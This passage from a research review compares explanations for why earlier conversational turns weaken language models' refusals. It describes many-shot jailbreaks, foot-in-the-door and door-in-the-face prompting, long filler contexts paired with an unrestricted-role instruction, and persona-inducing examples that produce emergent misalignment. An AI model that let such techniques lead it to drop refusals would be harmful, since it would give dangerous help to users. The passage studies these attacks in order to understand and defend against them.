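| Lawn sign, matching small sign | 16.7% | 76.0% | 0.59 |
| Three newer models, regulated substances | 47% | 83% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini, insult | 18.8% | 100% | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini, regulated drug | 0.7% | 100% | 0.99 |

The effect on the newer models is about twice the human average but smaller than in the lawn-sign experiment. On GPT-4o mini it is far larger than any effect psychologists find in people, some of whom always refuse. Because it had no exceptions in 2,000 conversations, it looks more like a setting that the first exchange switches on than like persuasion.

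The comparison is rough because the percentages measure different things. If half of a group of householders agree, the split reflects differences between people, since some are obliging and others would turn down anybody. When a model complies half the time, the variation comes from randomness in its word choice and from differences between the requests. Meincke and colleagues also chose substances for which the models' compliance could rise or fall, so the effect may be much smaller for requests that models firmly refuse.

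The commitment treatment is in effect a one-shot prompt. The rise in compliance from 47% to 83% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 5.5. The same multiplication would raise a compliance rate of 0.5% to only 2.7%, so the weak effect of one shot on Claude 2.0 does not contradict the strong effect here.

The effect appears in models under conditions that are harder to reconcile with the claim that models respond as people do. The same user asks again immediately, and asks for something harmful. Going by the experiments on people, earlier compliance should have little effect under these conditions, or the opposite effect.

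A defender of the parahuman view could answer that models learn from what people write, not from the results of psychology experiments. Writing about promises and loyalty may portray people as more consistent than they are, and a model that learned from it would exaggerate the human tendency. This reply is reasonable but makes the claim harder to test, since a model could then depart from human behaviour in either direction and still count as having learned its behaviour from people. More useful tests would vary the factors that matter in the human theories, such as how large the first request is or whether refusing it was a free choice, which neither study did.

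Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that newer models do resemble people in one way: they comply much less when they detect a persuasion tactic, as people often do. They also said they had to make some of their cues less obvious. Their examples are flattery and time pressure, which are easy to recognise in a single message. Opening with an easier question gives no such warning, which may partly explain why commitment remained so effective on the newer models.

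## The view that the model infers its role from the transcript

An earlier compliant answer is evidence about who is speaking, so it can make another compliant answer more likely even without any pressure to stay consistent. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. Because these stay constant, inferring them helps a model predict the speaker's next sentence. A forum member who has been rude in nine posts will probably be rude in the tenth, and pre-training rewards a model for predicting that.

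Marks and colleagues use the idea to predict the effects of training. They ask what sort of character would give each reply in the training data, and they expect the Assistant to become more like that character. On the inference account, replies in the context have a similar effect for as long as the context lasts. One harmful reply could come from a careful assistant that misjudged the request, but a hundred harmful replies are unlikely to come from such an assistant.

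### Two roles and a run of examples

Suppose that a model considers only two possible speakers, a careful assistant that refuses harmful requests and an unrestricted one that answers them. Before any examples, the odds that the speaker is unrestricted are one to a million. These are the prior odds. Each shot then has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that shot if the speaker is unrestricted divided by its probability if the speaker is careful. If every shot has the same ratio, Bayes' rule gives the odds after *n* shots, called the posterior odds:

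posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^*n*.

With a ratio of 2, every shot doubles the odds.

| Shots | Odds that the speaker is unrestricted | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 to 977 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1 to 31 | 3% |
| 20 | about even | 51% |
| 25 | 34 to 1 | 97% |
| 30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |

The number of shots needed for even odds is log(1/prior odds) divided by log(likelihood ratio). If each shot doubles the odds, refusal training that made the unrestricted speaker a thousand times less likely would add about ten shots. This resembles the finding by Anil's team that refusal training raised the intercept of the many-shot curve but did not change its exponent. On the inference account, the training lowered the prior odds without changing the likelihood ratio of each shot.

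A ratio of 2 is surprisingly low. A careful assistant would hardly ever write such replies, so one shot taken at face value should multiply the odds that the assistant is not a careful one by hundreds or thousands. Two or three shots should then be enough, but Claude 2.0 needed dozens. If it was inferring its role, it treated each shot as weak evidence, as a reader might if they suspected that somebody had made up the dialogue.

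The calculation does not depend on the model having agreed to anything. In the commitment experiment by Meincke and colleagues, a single easier answer multiplied the odds of compliance by about 5.5. On this account, that factor is the likelihood ratio of one shot.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component with a small weight *w* and a well-behaved one with the rest. A further quantity, *β*, measures how easy the two are to tell apart. It is a lower limit on the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that one sentence of bad behaviour supplies. They prove that if *w* is above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component, and that the prompt needs no more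 than

(1/*β*)(log(1/*w*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

sentences, where *ε* is the remaining gap between the two. With *w* at one in a million and *β* equal to log 2, the first term comes to the same 20 steps as in the table.

The theorem implies that if training makes a behaviour rare but still possible, a long enough prompt can still produce it. Wolf and colleagues also calculated how much some common protections increase the prompt length needed. A developer's safety instructions increase it roughly in proportion to their own length. Generating *n* replies and keeping the best adds only a term that grows with log *n*. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies become evidence for the careful speaker, so the user needs extra text to outweigh them.

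They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, using a questionnaire about agreeableness. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used its output as a stand-in. Their fitted values predicted that about three sentences would turn the chat model disagreeable, which is roughly what happened. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence. They estimated *β* at about 20. If the logarithms are natural, each sentence multiplied the odds by almost 500 million, so evidence about a role can be far stronger than in the worked example.

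The estimate of *β* was about five times smaller for the same kind of model before safety training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour less likely but also more distinctive, so each sentence of it is stronger evidence. The theorem assumes that a model is a mixture of this kind. It shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that any particular set of examples will work.

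### Where the simple version fails

In the worked example, the probability rises from 3% at 15 shots to 97% at 25. Claude 2.0's compliance with violent or hateful requests rose more slowly, from 14% at 64 shots to 39% at 205.

The mismatch is worse for the negative log-likelihood. If the model complies whenever it takes the unrestricted role and never otherwise, the value is 13.8 with no shots, 0.67 with 20 and less than 0.000001 with 40. Doubling the shots from 20 to 40 divides the value by more than 700,000. Under a power law with no floor, doubling the shots always divides it by the same factor, which is only 1.4 if the exponent is 0.5. Averaging over many questions would make the switch more gradual, because each question could have its own prior odds and switch at a different number of shots, but a model with one prior and one ratio can't produce the measured curve.

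One fix is to let the model consider many possible speakers, whose compliance rates range from 0 to 100%, with every rate equally likely at first. After *n* compliant answers, the chance that the next reply complies is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a result that goes back to Laplace. The chance of a refusal is therefore 1/(*n* + 2), which for large *n* is approximately a power law with an exponent of 1. The curve flattens because speakers who seldom comply soon become implausible, while those who comply 99% of the time remain plausible for hundreds of shots. This invented prior is unrealistic, since it makes the model comply half the time with no examples, but it shows that inference can produce a power law.

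Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a general formula for any number of hypotheses. If hypothesis *m* has prior probability *ρ*ₘ and gives each example the probability *p*ₘ, the expected probability of the next example is

Σ *ρ*ₘ *p*ₘ^(*n*+1) / Σ *ρ*ₘ *p*ₘ^*n*.

The general formula has too many unknown constants to fit to real data, so the fitted version has one probability for the correct hypothesis, another for all the rest, and a constant that lets a shot count as more or less than one full update. This makes the fitted version closer to the two-role model than the general formula is.

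They first trained small models on sequences from five artificial random processes in equal shares, so they knew the priors should be equal. The fitted priors were roughly equal. They then compared their formula with three others on these models and on seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned models answered reasoning problems, personality questions and harmful requests. The table gives the typical error as a percentage of the average value.

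| Formula | Small models, all data | Small models, predicted from the first 5% of the curve | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8% | 4.9% | 16.3% |
| Power law | 2.7% | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Power law, finite at zero shots | 2.7% | 11.4% | 16.4% |
| Logistic | 2.7% | 8.1% | 16.0% |

On the artificial data, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning. Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant on the real models.

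Arora and colleagues also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its training as an assistant. The training lowered the fitted prior for harmful behaviour, but enough examples still raised the posterior to its ceiling. This supports the idea that refusal training mostly changes the model's prior. But in the small models, one common method of training on pairs of better and worse outputs also changed what the models had learned about each process, and all four formulas fitted worse as that training went on. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuning, which flattened the many-shot curve, may be a similar case. It trained the model on many runs of harmful answers that ended in a proper reply, which would make earlier answers weaker evidence about the next one.

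### Evidence that counts for less

Bigelow and colleagues keep the two hypotheses but give each additional shot less weight than the one before. In their model, the evidence from *N* shots grows in proportion to *N*^(1−*d*), where *d* is a discount. If *d* is 0.5, a hundred shots provide ten times the evidence of one. In the worked example, the odds would then be even at about 400 shots instead of 20, and the rise from 3% to 97% would occur between 225 and 625 shots.

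A discount is plausible because a hundred examples that one person selected for one purpose reveal less than a hundred independent observations. But Bigelow and colleagues base the form of the discount on the measured power laws and don't derive it from anything about speakers. Even with the discount, their curve falls faster than any power law beyond the switch.

They tested the model on Llama 3.1 8B with five collections of yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and moral nihilism, using up to 128 shots. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state to push it towards a trait. In their theory, steering changes the prior odds and examples supply evidence, so the two should add up on a logarithmic scale:

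log odds = *a* × steering strength + *b* + *γN*^(1−*d*).

They estimated the four constants *a*, *b*, *γ* and *d* from the model's answers at some steering strengths and used them to predict its answers at others. Predicted and actual answers correlated at *r* = 0.98, and the predicted and actual numbers of shots at the switch at *r* = 0.97.

The result goes beyond fitting a curve to the number of shots, which couldn't predict how far steering would move the switch. Still, any logistic regression adds influences in log odds, so the good fit supports the additive form more directly than it supports the claim that something in the model works like a belief. The tests also used fairly small models and one-word answers, and the formula fits averages better than individual results.

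### Copying circuits

Induction heads, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021, may carry out part of this inference. An induction head is a small circuit in a transformer, the network design behind most language models. It finds an earlier passage that resembles the current one and makes the model more likely to repeat what followed. If an unusual first name came with a surname on page one, the circuit helps the model supply the surname on page three. In a many-shot prompt, an answer follows every harmful question, so a circuit that matched passages by meaning would make another answer more likely.

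Anil's team at Anthropic analysed an averaging mechanism that is a simplified version of an induction head. They also analysed a second version, and both produce power laws.

The network might carry out the inference by copying, or copying might make inference unnecessary, since a circuit can continue a pattern without representing any speaker. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities if the model's final behaviour does not appear in the context and so cannot have been copied from it.

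### From examples to a character

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers containing harmless biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, leaving out his name and any political or ethical opinions. The probability that the model identified itself as Hitler rose with the number of facts, along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at about six. Its answers to 38 unrelated questions on subjects such as daily life and ethics also became worse, with an automatic judge's average score for acceptable values falling from about 91 to 74 out of 100.

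The context contained no bad behaviour to copy and no request that an assistant ought to refuse, so neither repetition nor commitment to an earlier decision explains the change well. Kim, Berczi and Ududec extended the work to nine personas and thirteen models, and found that the models adopted the persona's identity more than half of the time after 3 to 10 facts. Models given facts about harmless figures gave almost no harmful answers, while those given facts about harmful figures gave them at rates of up to 80%.

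In *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, Radmard (2025) used even less informative text. He instructed models to play either a safe adviser or one that gives bad advice in a single field, then had them answer nonsense questions with "yes" or "no". He put those questions and answers into a new conversation without the instructions. In most cases, the bad adviser's answers made unsafe advice more likely than random answers to the same questions did. But he had picked the questions on which the two advisers differed most, and the effect was uneven. On one model, it reversed when he left out the instruction to play a role at the first stage.

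Bad examples on a narrow subject can have broad effects too. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work by Afonin and others in which conversations containing risky financial advice moved a model's internal state into a region associated with an "evil" persona, without fine-tuning. This kind of effect has been studied more in training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on incorrect advice in any one of several fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. According to Marks and colleagues, the internal feature that most strongly controls this change also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. The bad advice seems to have made an existing character more likely instead of creating a new one.

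Measurements of models' internal activity are consistent with this view. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps the characters a model can play and finds that the main direction of variation runs from the Assistant to characters unlike it. Marks and colleagues add that emotional conversations can make a model drift away from the Assistant in this direction. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a model fine-tuned to have an evil persona. It finds that successful jailbreaks matching the persona strongly activate the corresponding direction, while failed direct requests barely activate it. The two groups differ in both prompt type and outcome, so the comparison doesn't show that the persona causes the compliance.

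Some results fit this view less well. Berczi and colleagues found that examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced almost no change of persona, even when there were 90 of them. They suggest that such facts don't point to any coherent character in the pre-training data. Yet Marks and colleagues cite a model that, after fine-tuning on archaic bird names, gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were the nineteenth century. A suitable character evidently exists, and the inference account doesn't explain why fine-tuning can bring it out when examples in the context can't.

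*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared 32 facts about one historical figure with 32 facts drawn at random from fourteen others. The mixed facts had about three quarters of the effect (0.67 against 0.88 on the paper's measure), although they describe no single person. Much of the effect may therefore come from a general impression of the past. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, question whether narrow fine-tuning produces anything consistent enough to be called a character.

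### Bem's observer and the model as reader

The closest parallel in psychology is Bem's theory that people interpret their own behaviour as an outsider would. A model continuing a transcript also infers what a speaker is like from what the speaker has done, and then writes that speaker's next line.

Models seem to recognise their own writing in this way too. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, Asvin G. (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. It gave a probability of 85 to 88% for its own summaries and close to zero for human ones. The probability was about as high for summaries written by the version of the model without assistant training. For summaries the model had written in character, it was 89% for a librarian but 5% for a pirate. The model was judging whether the text sounded like the Assistant, which an outside reader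 could also do. G. suggests that it compares how probable the text is under two possible authors, though his evidence is correlational and doesn't identify the circuit. If he is right, the model could mistake a scripted reply in the Assistant's style for its own.

Bem's rule about outside reasons also has a counterpart. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it broadly hostile, but Marks and colleagues report that this doesn't happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The request explains the code, much as a payment explains a favour, so the code is no longer a sign of bad character. This finding is about training, and the equivalent test within a context would vary whether the earlier requests gave the assistant a good reason to comply.

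A householder remembers signing the petition and may still think of herself as helpful two weeks later, whereas a model has no memory of having acted apart from the transcript. During a conversation, the software stores numbers that the model computed from earlier text, and *Where is the Mind?* presents evidence that a persona persists because the model uses them. But the same text would produce the same numbers again, whoever wrote it, and none of them carry over to the next conversation. The model forms no lasting attitude, even if, as *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues, adjusting to examples counts mathematically as a form of learning with a limited ability to generalise.

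A model may also have an internal cue that Bem's observer lacks. G. cites work he did with Lindsey showing that models trained as assistants can tell when they are generating text themselves, because their predictions become unusually certain. This could help a model distinguish its own replies from scripted ones while it is writing, but when it is later asked to continue a finished transcript, it is again reading the earlier replies rather than generating them.

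### Does "inference" only rename the curve?

A critic can object that the formulas fit the compliance curve without explaining it, because researchers estimate the prior odds, the likelihood ratio and the discount from that same curve. If a model resists 200 shots, they can infer that its prior was low, and if its compliance rises slowly, they can infer that the discount is high. Arora and colleagues concede much of this. They conclude that real models are compatible with Bayesian inference, but don't claim to have proved that the models perform it, because formulas with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

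The view that the model infers its role adds something new when it predicts more than the shape of the curve, as it does for steering. It also explains why, for Claude 2.0, varied harmful examples carried over to a new subject but examples from a single category did not. The effect of harmless biographical facts is stronger evidence, because a theory about repeated compliance gives no reason to expect it.

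This view makes a wrong prediction about order. The two-role model multiplies its factors, and their order doesn't affect the product, so a refusal should count equally wherever it appears. But in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, one refusal at the end of a many-shot prompt stopped most of the attacks, while the same refusal at the start made little difference. A model that allowed for speakers changing their behaviour would give recent turns more weight. This might repair the theory, but it would add another constant.

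It is also uncertain what the model infers. When someone tried to repeat Berczi's experiment with 15 facts, Llama 3.3 70B commented in its replies that the user seemed to be assembling a profile of a person. Berczi and colleagues answered that they had seen this too, and that the effect of examples in the context is largely role-play, in which the model infers which character the user wants. *Personascope* likewise distinguishes adopting a persona on the surface from holding it deeply. The examples in a many-shot prompt could also serve as an implicit instruction to answer everything. The model would still be making an inference from the transcript, but about what the user wants rather than about the speaker's character.

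## The view that long contexts weaken refusal whatever they contain

The commitment and inference explanations both depend on what the context shows an assistant doing. Kim and colleagues argue that a long prompt weakens refusal almost regardless of what it contains, and that examples of compliance are only one way to make a prompt long.

### Replacing the harmful examples

Kim and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful questions, chosen because models refused to answer them when the prompt contained nothing else. GPT-4o judged the replies.

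To separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of examples, the researchers filled the 128,000 tokens with 128 long harmful examples, 512 medium ones or 2,048 short ones. Llama 3.1 70B complied with 88%, 85% and 80% of the questions, respectively. When the prompt held only 128 medium examples, which took up a quarter of the space, it complied with 4%, compared with 88% for the same number of long ones.

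The next table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B complied after different kinds of filler. The nonsense filler is Latin-like placeholder text, and the essays are by the programmer Paul Graham. With no filler, the model complied about 3% of the time.

| Filler | About 2,000 tokens | About 8,000 | About 32,000 | About 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
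| Harmless questions and answers | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Nonsense questions and answers | 61% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Nonsense prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 95% |

At full length, the nonsense prose weakened refusal more than the harmful examples did, even though it contains no questions, no answers and no assistant. Repeating a single harmless exchange 512 times raised compliance to about 85%. Kim and colleagues conclude that filters that look for harmful content in the prompt will miss much of the problem.

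### A curve with a dip in it

Kim and colleagues found that as the context grows, compliance peaks early, falls, and rises again near the maximum length. With harmful examples, Llama 3.1 70B's compliance rose from 3% to 49% after two shots, fell to 4% after eight, and stayed about that low until somewhere between 256 and 512 shots. With essays, the early peak came later, at roughly 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

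If length alone weakened refusal, the model should comply more often at 32,000 tokens than at 2,000. Of the five fillers in the table, only the essays show that increase. With nonsense prose the model complied less often, and with the other three fillers it complied less often or about as often.

The second rise also depends on the model. After 128,000 tokens of harmful examples, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 87% of the questions, but the 14B and 72B versions complied with 14% and 4%, and the two smaller Llama models with none. In a separate test of Gemini 1.5 Pro with essays as filler, compliance fell from 16% with no filler to under 1% with the most. Since the six main models accept at most 128,000 tokens, the second rise may occur because they break down near that limit, rather than as the end of a gradual process.

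The table is also evidence against the claim that length is the main factor. Compliance ranges from 2% to 91% at 8,000 tokens and from 15% to 95% at 128,000, so prompts of equal length can have very different effects. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that a prompt can weaken refusal without containing any harmful examples.

### The instruction at the start of the prompt

Even the narrower claim needs a qualification, because every test with harmless or meaningless filler began with an instruction that gave the model a role without restrictions. Kim and colleagues also tried an ordinary instruction to be helpful, but only with harmful examples. With that instruction, no model complied with more than 6% of the questions at any length up to 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B complied with 92%, Llama 3.1 70B with 78% and Qwen 2.5 14B with 22%, while the other three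 models complied with 4% or less.

The experiments don't include an ordinary instruction followed by harmless filler, which would test the length account most directly. Without that combination, we can't tell whether length itself makes a model comply or only makes it more likely to obey an instruction to misbehave.

The harmless questions and answers are also a poor control for earlier compliance, because they show an assistant granting hundreds of small requests. This resembles Freedman and Fraser's procedure more than a prompt full of harmful examples does. Someone who favours commitment or inference could cite those results as support, but not the results from the essays or the nonsense prose.

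### Reconciling this with the many-shot results

On Claude 2.0, varied examples weakened refusal more than examples from a single category. Length alone does not easily explain this, because the single-category prompts were long too. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied examples. They suggest that the source of the examples matters. Theirs came from public datasets, while Anil's team had a model without safety training write new ones.

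Another difference between the designs is that Anil's team asked about subjects that the examples had left out, while Kim and colleagues used the same 50 questions with every collection. The subject of the examples also mattered more than Kim and colleagues suggest. At full length, Llama 3.1 70B complied with 43% of the questions after examples about discrimination and with all of them after examples about crime.

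Training probably explains part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3.1 reported training it to resist many-shot attacks. Such training might make a model more likely to refuse after a run of harmful examples without giving it a comparable defence against essays. Results from Llama 3.1 8B without assistant training fit this explanation. That model became more likely to comply after harmful examples but not after harmless ones, as the inference account predicts. After assistant training, it resisted the harmful examples better and the harmless ones worse.

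The choice of measure also matters, as it did for Claude 2.0. Kim and colleagues compared success rates with negative log-likelihood on Llama 3.1 8B. As they added shots, negative log-likelihood fell steadily, but the success rate stayed near zero at most lengths. Their harmful examples may therefore have had an effect that success rates, their main measure, did not show.

Kim and colleagues distrust negative log-likelihood because it tends to fall as a context grows, regardless of how well the attack works. Harmless text of the same length could be used to test this objection. If it raised the probability of harmful answers by as much, the power law would be weak evidence for an effect of earlier compliance. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to combine both instructions with harmful and harmless filler at several lengths, on models with and without many-shot training, and record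 both measures.

### Padding a plain request

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the missing condition. They gave models harmful multi-step tasks using simulated tools, and padded the prompts with random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other tasks.

Longer contexts affected refusal differently in different models. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell. It fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested, up to 150,000 tokens.

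Long padding also damaged the models' general abilities. At 200,000 tokens Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete harmless tasks either, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it could carry out harmful ones. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the additional refusals. A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refused because the request was harmful or because the long context had impaired it.

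*LongGuard* (2026) points to a possible mechanism, though it studied a different kind of system: classifiers that companies use to detect unsafe text. As harmless text around an unsafe passage grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000, the share of unsafe cases the classifiers detected fell from 76% to 25%. When the unsafe passage was repeated as the text grew, they still detected about 67% at 32,000 tokens. Diluting the unsafe text caused most of the drop, and length itself had a smaller effect.

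If chat models recognise harmful requests in a similar way, essays could make a harmful request harder to recognise, while a hundred harmful examples would make it easier. That would fit the results for Llama 3.1 70B at 8,000 tokens. It would not explain why harmful examples worked so well on Claude 2.0, and nobody has shown that refusal in chat models depends on the same process.

### A user who keeps asking

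In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who pursued one harmful aim throughout the conversation. The user opened with a request either for specialised medical advice or about weapons. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

They counted messages from both sides, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the shorter conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed all the branches. For the longer ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations per model and request.

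| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The classifier rated a growing share of the simulated user's messages safe, about half or more after depth 30 to 40, while the assistant's replies continued to get worse. Salmani and Lewis infer that the history of the conversation matters as well as the latest message. They add that a message can look safe and still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. A request for more detail, for example, sounds innocent if one ignores what the detail is about.

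They also say they can't separate the effect of the conversation's length from the effects of the user's repetition or the assistant's earlier concessions, because all three grow together. But roughly 70% of the total decline had occurred by the sixth reply, when the conversation was probably still short compared with the prompts that Kim and colleagues used. Very long contexts wouldn't explain so early a fall. Repetition or earlier concessions could explain it more easily, and they could also explain the early peak in Kim's curve, if that peak has the same cause.

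A better test would put the harmful request at the end of an equally long conversation about something else. Another would keep the user's messages but replace the assistant's concessions with refusals. The study also covers only two requests and relies on one classifier, which may rate a borderline reply as more harmful when it follows a hostile conversation.

### Decline on ordinary tasks

Models might refuse less in long conversations simply because they do most things worse there. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, given either in one message or in pieces over several turns. Splitting the task lowered average performance by 39%.

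Length did not cause the decline, which appeared in conversations of only two turns. Models that received all the same pieces in a single message kept 95% of their original performance. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess at a solution before they had the full problem and then rely too much on the guess. Repeating all the information in a final message helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 93% with the task in one message, 59% with it in pieces, and 77% with the pieces followed by a full restatement.

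Newer models still show a decline, but by different amounts. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 out of 100 on the opening question to 59 on later ones. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of context length with that of a model's earlier replies. An automatic judge checked 729 responses by GPT-5.2 to real conversations and found 104 in which something from an earlier reply, such as a false fact or a setting from old code, had wrongly carried over. The researchers took the 96 of the three most common types, replaced all the earlier replies with unrelated text of equal length, and had the model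 answer again. The judge found no carry-over in the 96 new responses.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, since a model can hardly repeat a false fact from a reply that is no longer in its context. Still, an equal amount of unrelated text did not produce the same kinds of error. In one case GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, so it seems to have mistaken the filler for its own writing. Neither this study nor Laban's measured refusal, but both suggest that a model's earlier replies can harm its later ones in ways that context length alone does not.

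### What a developer has reported

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that in long interactions with ChatGPT, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of ChatGPT correctly pointing to a suicide hotline at first and then, after many messages, giving an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Independent research supports the warning. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of cases, and in 41.1% when the researchers included 350 more of the earlier messages. Those messages came from troubled conversations, so the increase may not be due to length alone.

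The decline is not inevitable, and a long history can make a model more careful if its developer trains it to use that history. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports reliability above 95% for the company's updated models in a set of difficult long conversations. OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to consider earlier signs of danger when interpreting a request. According to its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others.

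Forgetting may be part of the cause in models that work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. Of these reports, this one comes closest to showing an effect of length alone, but it concerns instructions given for a task, not refusals learned in training.

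### Why nonsense leaves no room for psychology

If the length account is right, the comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect fails because the model need not have complied with anything earlier. A page of placeholder Latin contains no agreement to stay consistent with and no conduct from which to infer a helpful or unrestricted character. If a householder accepted a lawn sign because the caller had first read out a long, irrelevant text, neither Bem's nor Cialdini's account could explain it, and a psychologist would look instead at fatigue or distraction.

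Context length can't explain everything, since a single short exchange can also change a model's next reply. But to attribute a many-shot result to earlier compliance, researchers must also test a prompt of the same length, with the same instruction, in which nobody complies with anything.

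## How earlier answers, refusals and gradual steps affect the next reply

Adding one short exchange before the real request can distinguish the three accounts. If context length weakens refusal, the exchange should make almost no difference, whatever it contains. If a model acts on commitment, it should tend to repeat its earlier choice, whether it complied or refused. On the inference account, the effect depends on what the earlier reply suggests about the speaker. A refusal should suggest a careful speaker, but a harmless answer could suggest either a careful speaker or a careless one.

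Jordan tested how earlier answers and earlier refusals affected replies to the same requests. He focused mainly on the door-in-the-face technique, which reverses foot-in-the-door by opening with a large request that the other person turns down.

### Asking people for too much

Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 1975. They asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, according to Oliver Genschow's article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some students had first refused a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. Of these students, 50.0% then agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 16.7% of those asked only about the trip.

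Genschow, Westfal and colleagues repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and found similar rates (*Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, 2021). One control group first received another request about as small as the zoo trip. People in that group agreed to the trip less often than those who had turned down the extreme request, so hearing two requests in a row does not by itself explain the effect.

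The foot-in-the-door effect is small across many studies. Jordan cites reviews with average correlations between 0.07 and 0.15, which means a difference of 7 to 15 percentage points if half of all participants comply. The effect is larger when the request is for a good cause, and an outrageous opening request can reduce agreement to below the control rate.

The door-in-the-face technique, which follows a large, refused request with a smaller one, needs the same person to make both requests without delay, as happens in a chat. Chartrand and colleagues found that the foot-in-the-door technique backfired under these same conditions. If models responded as people do, a user should therefore be more likely to get compliance by starting with a large request that the model refuses than with a small one that it grants.

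### Four ways to start a conversation

Each of Jordan's 60 requests asks for the model's own opinion on which member of some class of institutions is worst, such as which advertising agency is most complacent about its known problems. An answer would hardly help anyone do harm, but models often decline to give one. Jordan kept only requests that Claude Opus 5 had refused at least once in four tries.

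He made each request in four conditions. In one, the request was the whole conversation. In another, the model first answered a neutral question on the same topic, such as what services advertising agencies offer. In the door-in-the-face condition, the user first asked the model to rank every agency, declare the ranking objectively correct, and say that anyone who disagreed was a fool or brainwashed. In the last, the user opened with the same kind of extreme request on a different topic. The models wrote all their own replies, unlike in the many-shot experiments.

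The table shows how often each model complied with the final request. Each figure comes from 600 conversations.

| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a larger version | After an unrelated large request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | 13.5% |
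| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 0.3% |
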